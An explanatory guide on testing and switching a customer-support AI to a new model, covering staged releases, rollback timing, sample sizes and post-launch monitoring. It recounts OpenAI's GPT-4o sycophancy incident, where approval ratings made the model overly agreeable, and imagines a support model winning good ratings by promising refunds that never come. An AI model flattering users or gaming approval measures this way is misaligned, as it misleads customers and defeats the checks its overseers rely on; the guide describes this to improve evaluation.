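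OpenAI's offline results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the other results were positive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement on the withdrawal, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

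The live experiment may have missed the fault because it measured approval, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added such ratings as a training signal for the update, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. People often like agreement, so a model that had learned to agree could do well in the experiment for the wrong reason.

A support model could likewise pass a live test by promising refunds. Customers would rate the replies highly and close their tickets, and would complain only after the refunds failed to arrive. The company should therefore measure some outcomes weeks later and keep its limits on particular faults even when customers seem pleased. OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when the live measures look good.

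### Releasing to a few customers first

In a *staged release*, the company sends a small share of real tickets to the candidate, increases the share in steps, and returns to the old model (a *rollback*) if something goes wrong. Toloka recommends this for GPT-5.6 because the new models fixed some old failures but introduced new ones.

A limited release tests the candidate on requests that aren't in the log and shows how customers respond to its answers. It also covers more tickets than a replay. Suppose the candidate has a serious fault that affects one ticket in 1,000. A replay of 400 tickets has a 33% chance of including at least one case. If the company gives the candidate 5% of its 100,000 monthly tickets, the candidate handles about 1,150 in a week, and the chance rises to 68%. The fault would affect about one customer that week, compared with about 23 if the company had switched everyone.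 Staff should read a sample of the live answers, because somebody still has to notice the fault.

Measuring quality takes longer live than in a replay because only one model answers each ticket. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 83%, the company needs about 2,600 tickets per model, which takes eight days if each model gets 10% of traffic. In a replay where 12% of tickets change result between models, about 1,040 tickets answered by both are enough. In the live test, each customer should stay with one model for a whole conversation so that the candidate doesn't have to continue what the current model began.

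The company should write down in advance what would make it stop the switch, such as any leak of private data or a set rise in reopened tickets. It also needs to keep monitoring after the full switch. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant did somewhat, but not significantly, worse than its predecessor on an offline test of emotional reliance, while OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments. OpenAI said it would continue monitoring after launch to investigate the discrepancy.

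A rollback takes time, and it doesn't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. If a company's support agent has paid the wrong refunds in the meantime, the company also has to find and correct each one.

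A company can roll back only while the old model is still available. If it gets 60 days' notice of a retirement and spends 50 of them testing, it has ten days after switching to the new model in which it can still go back. After the shutdown date, its only fallback is another candidate that has already passed the same test.
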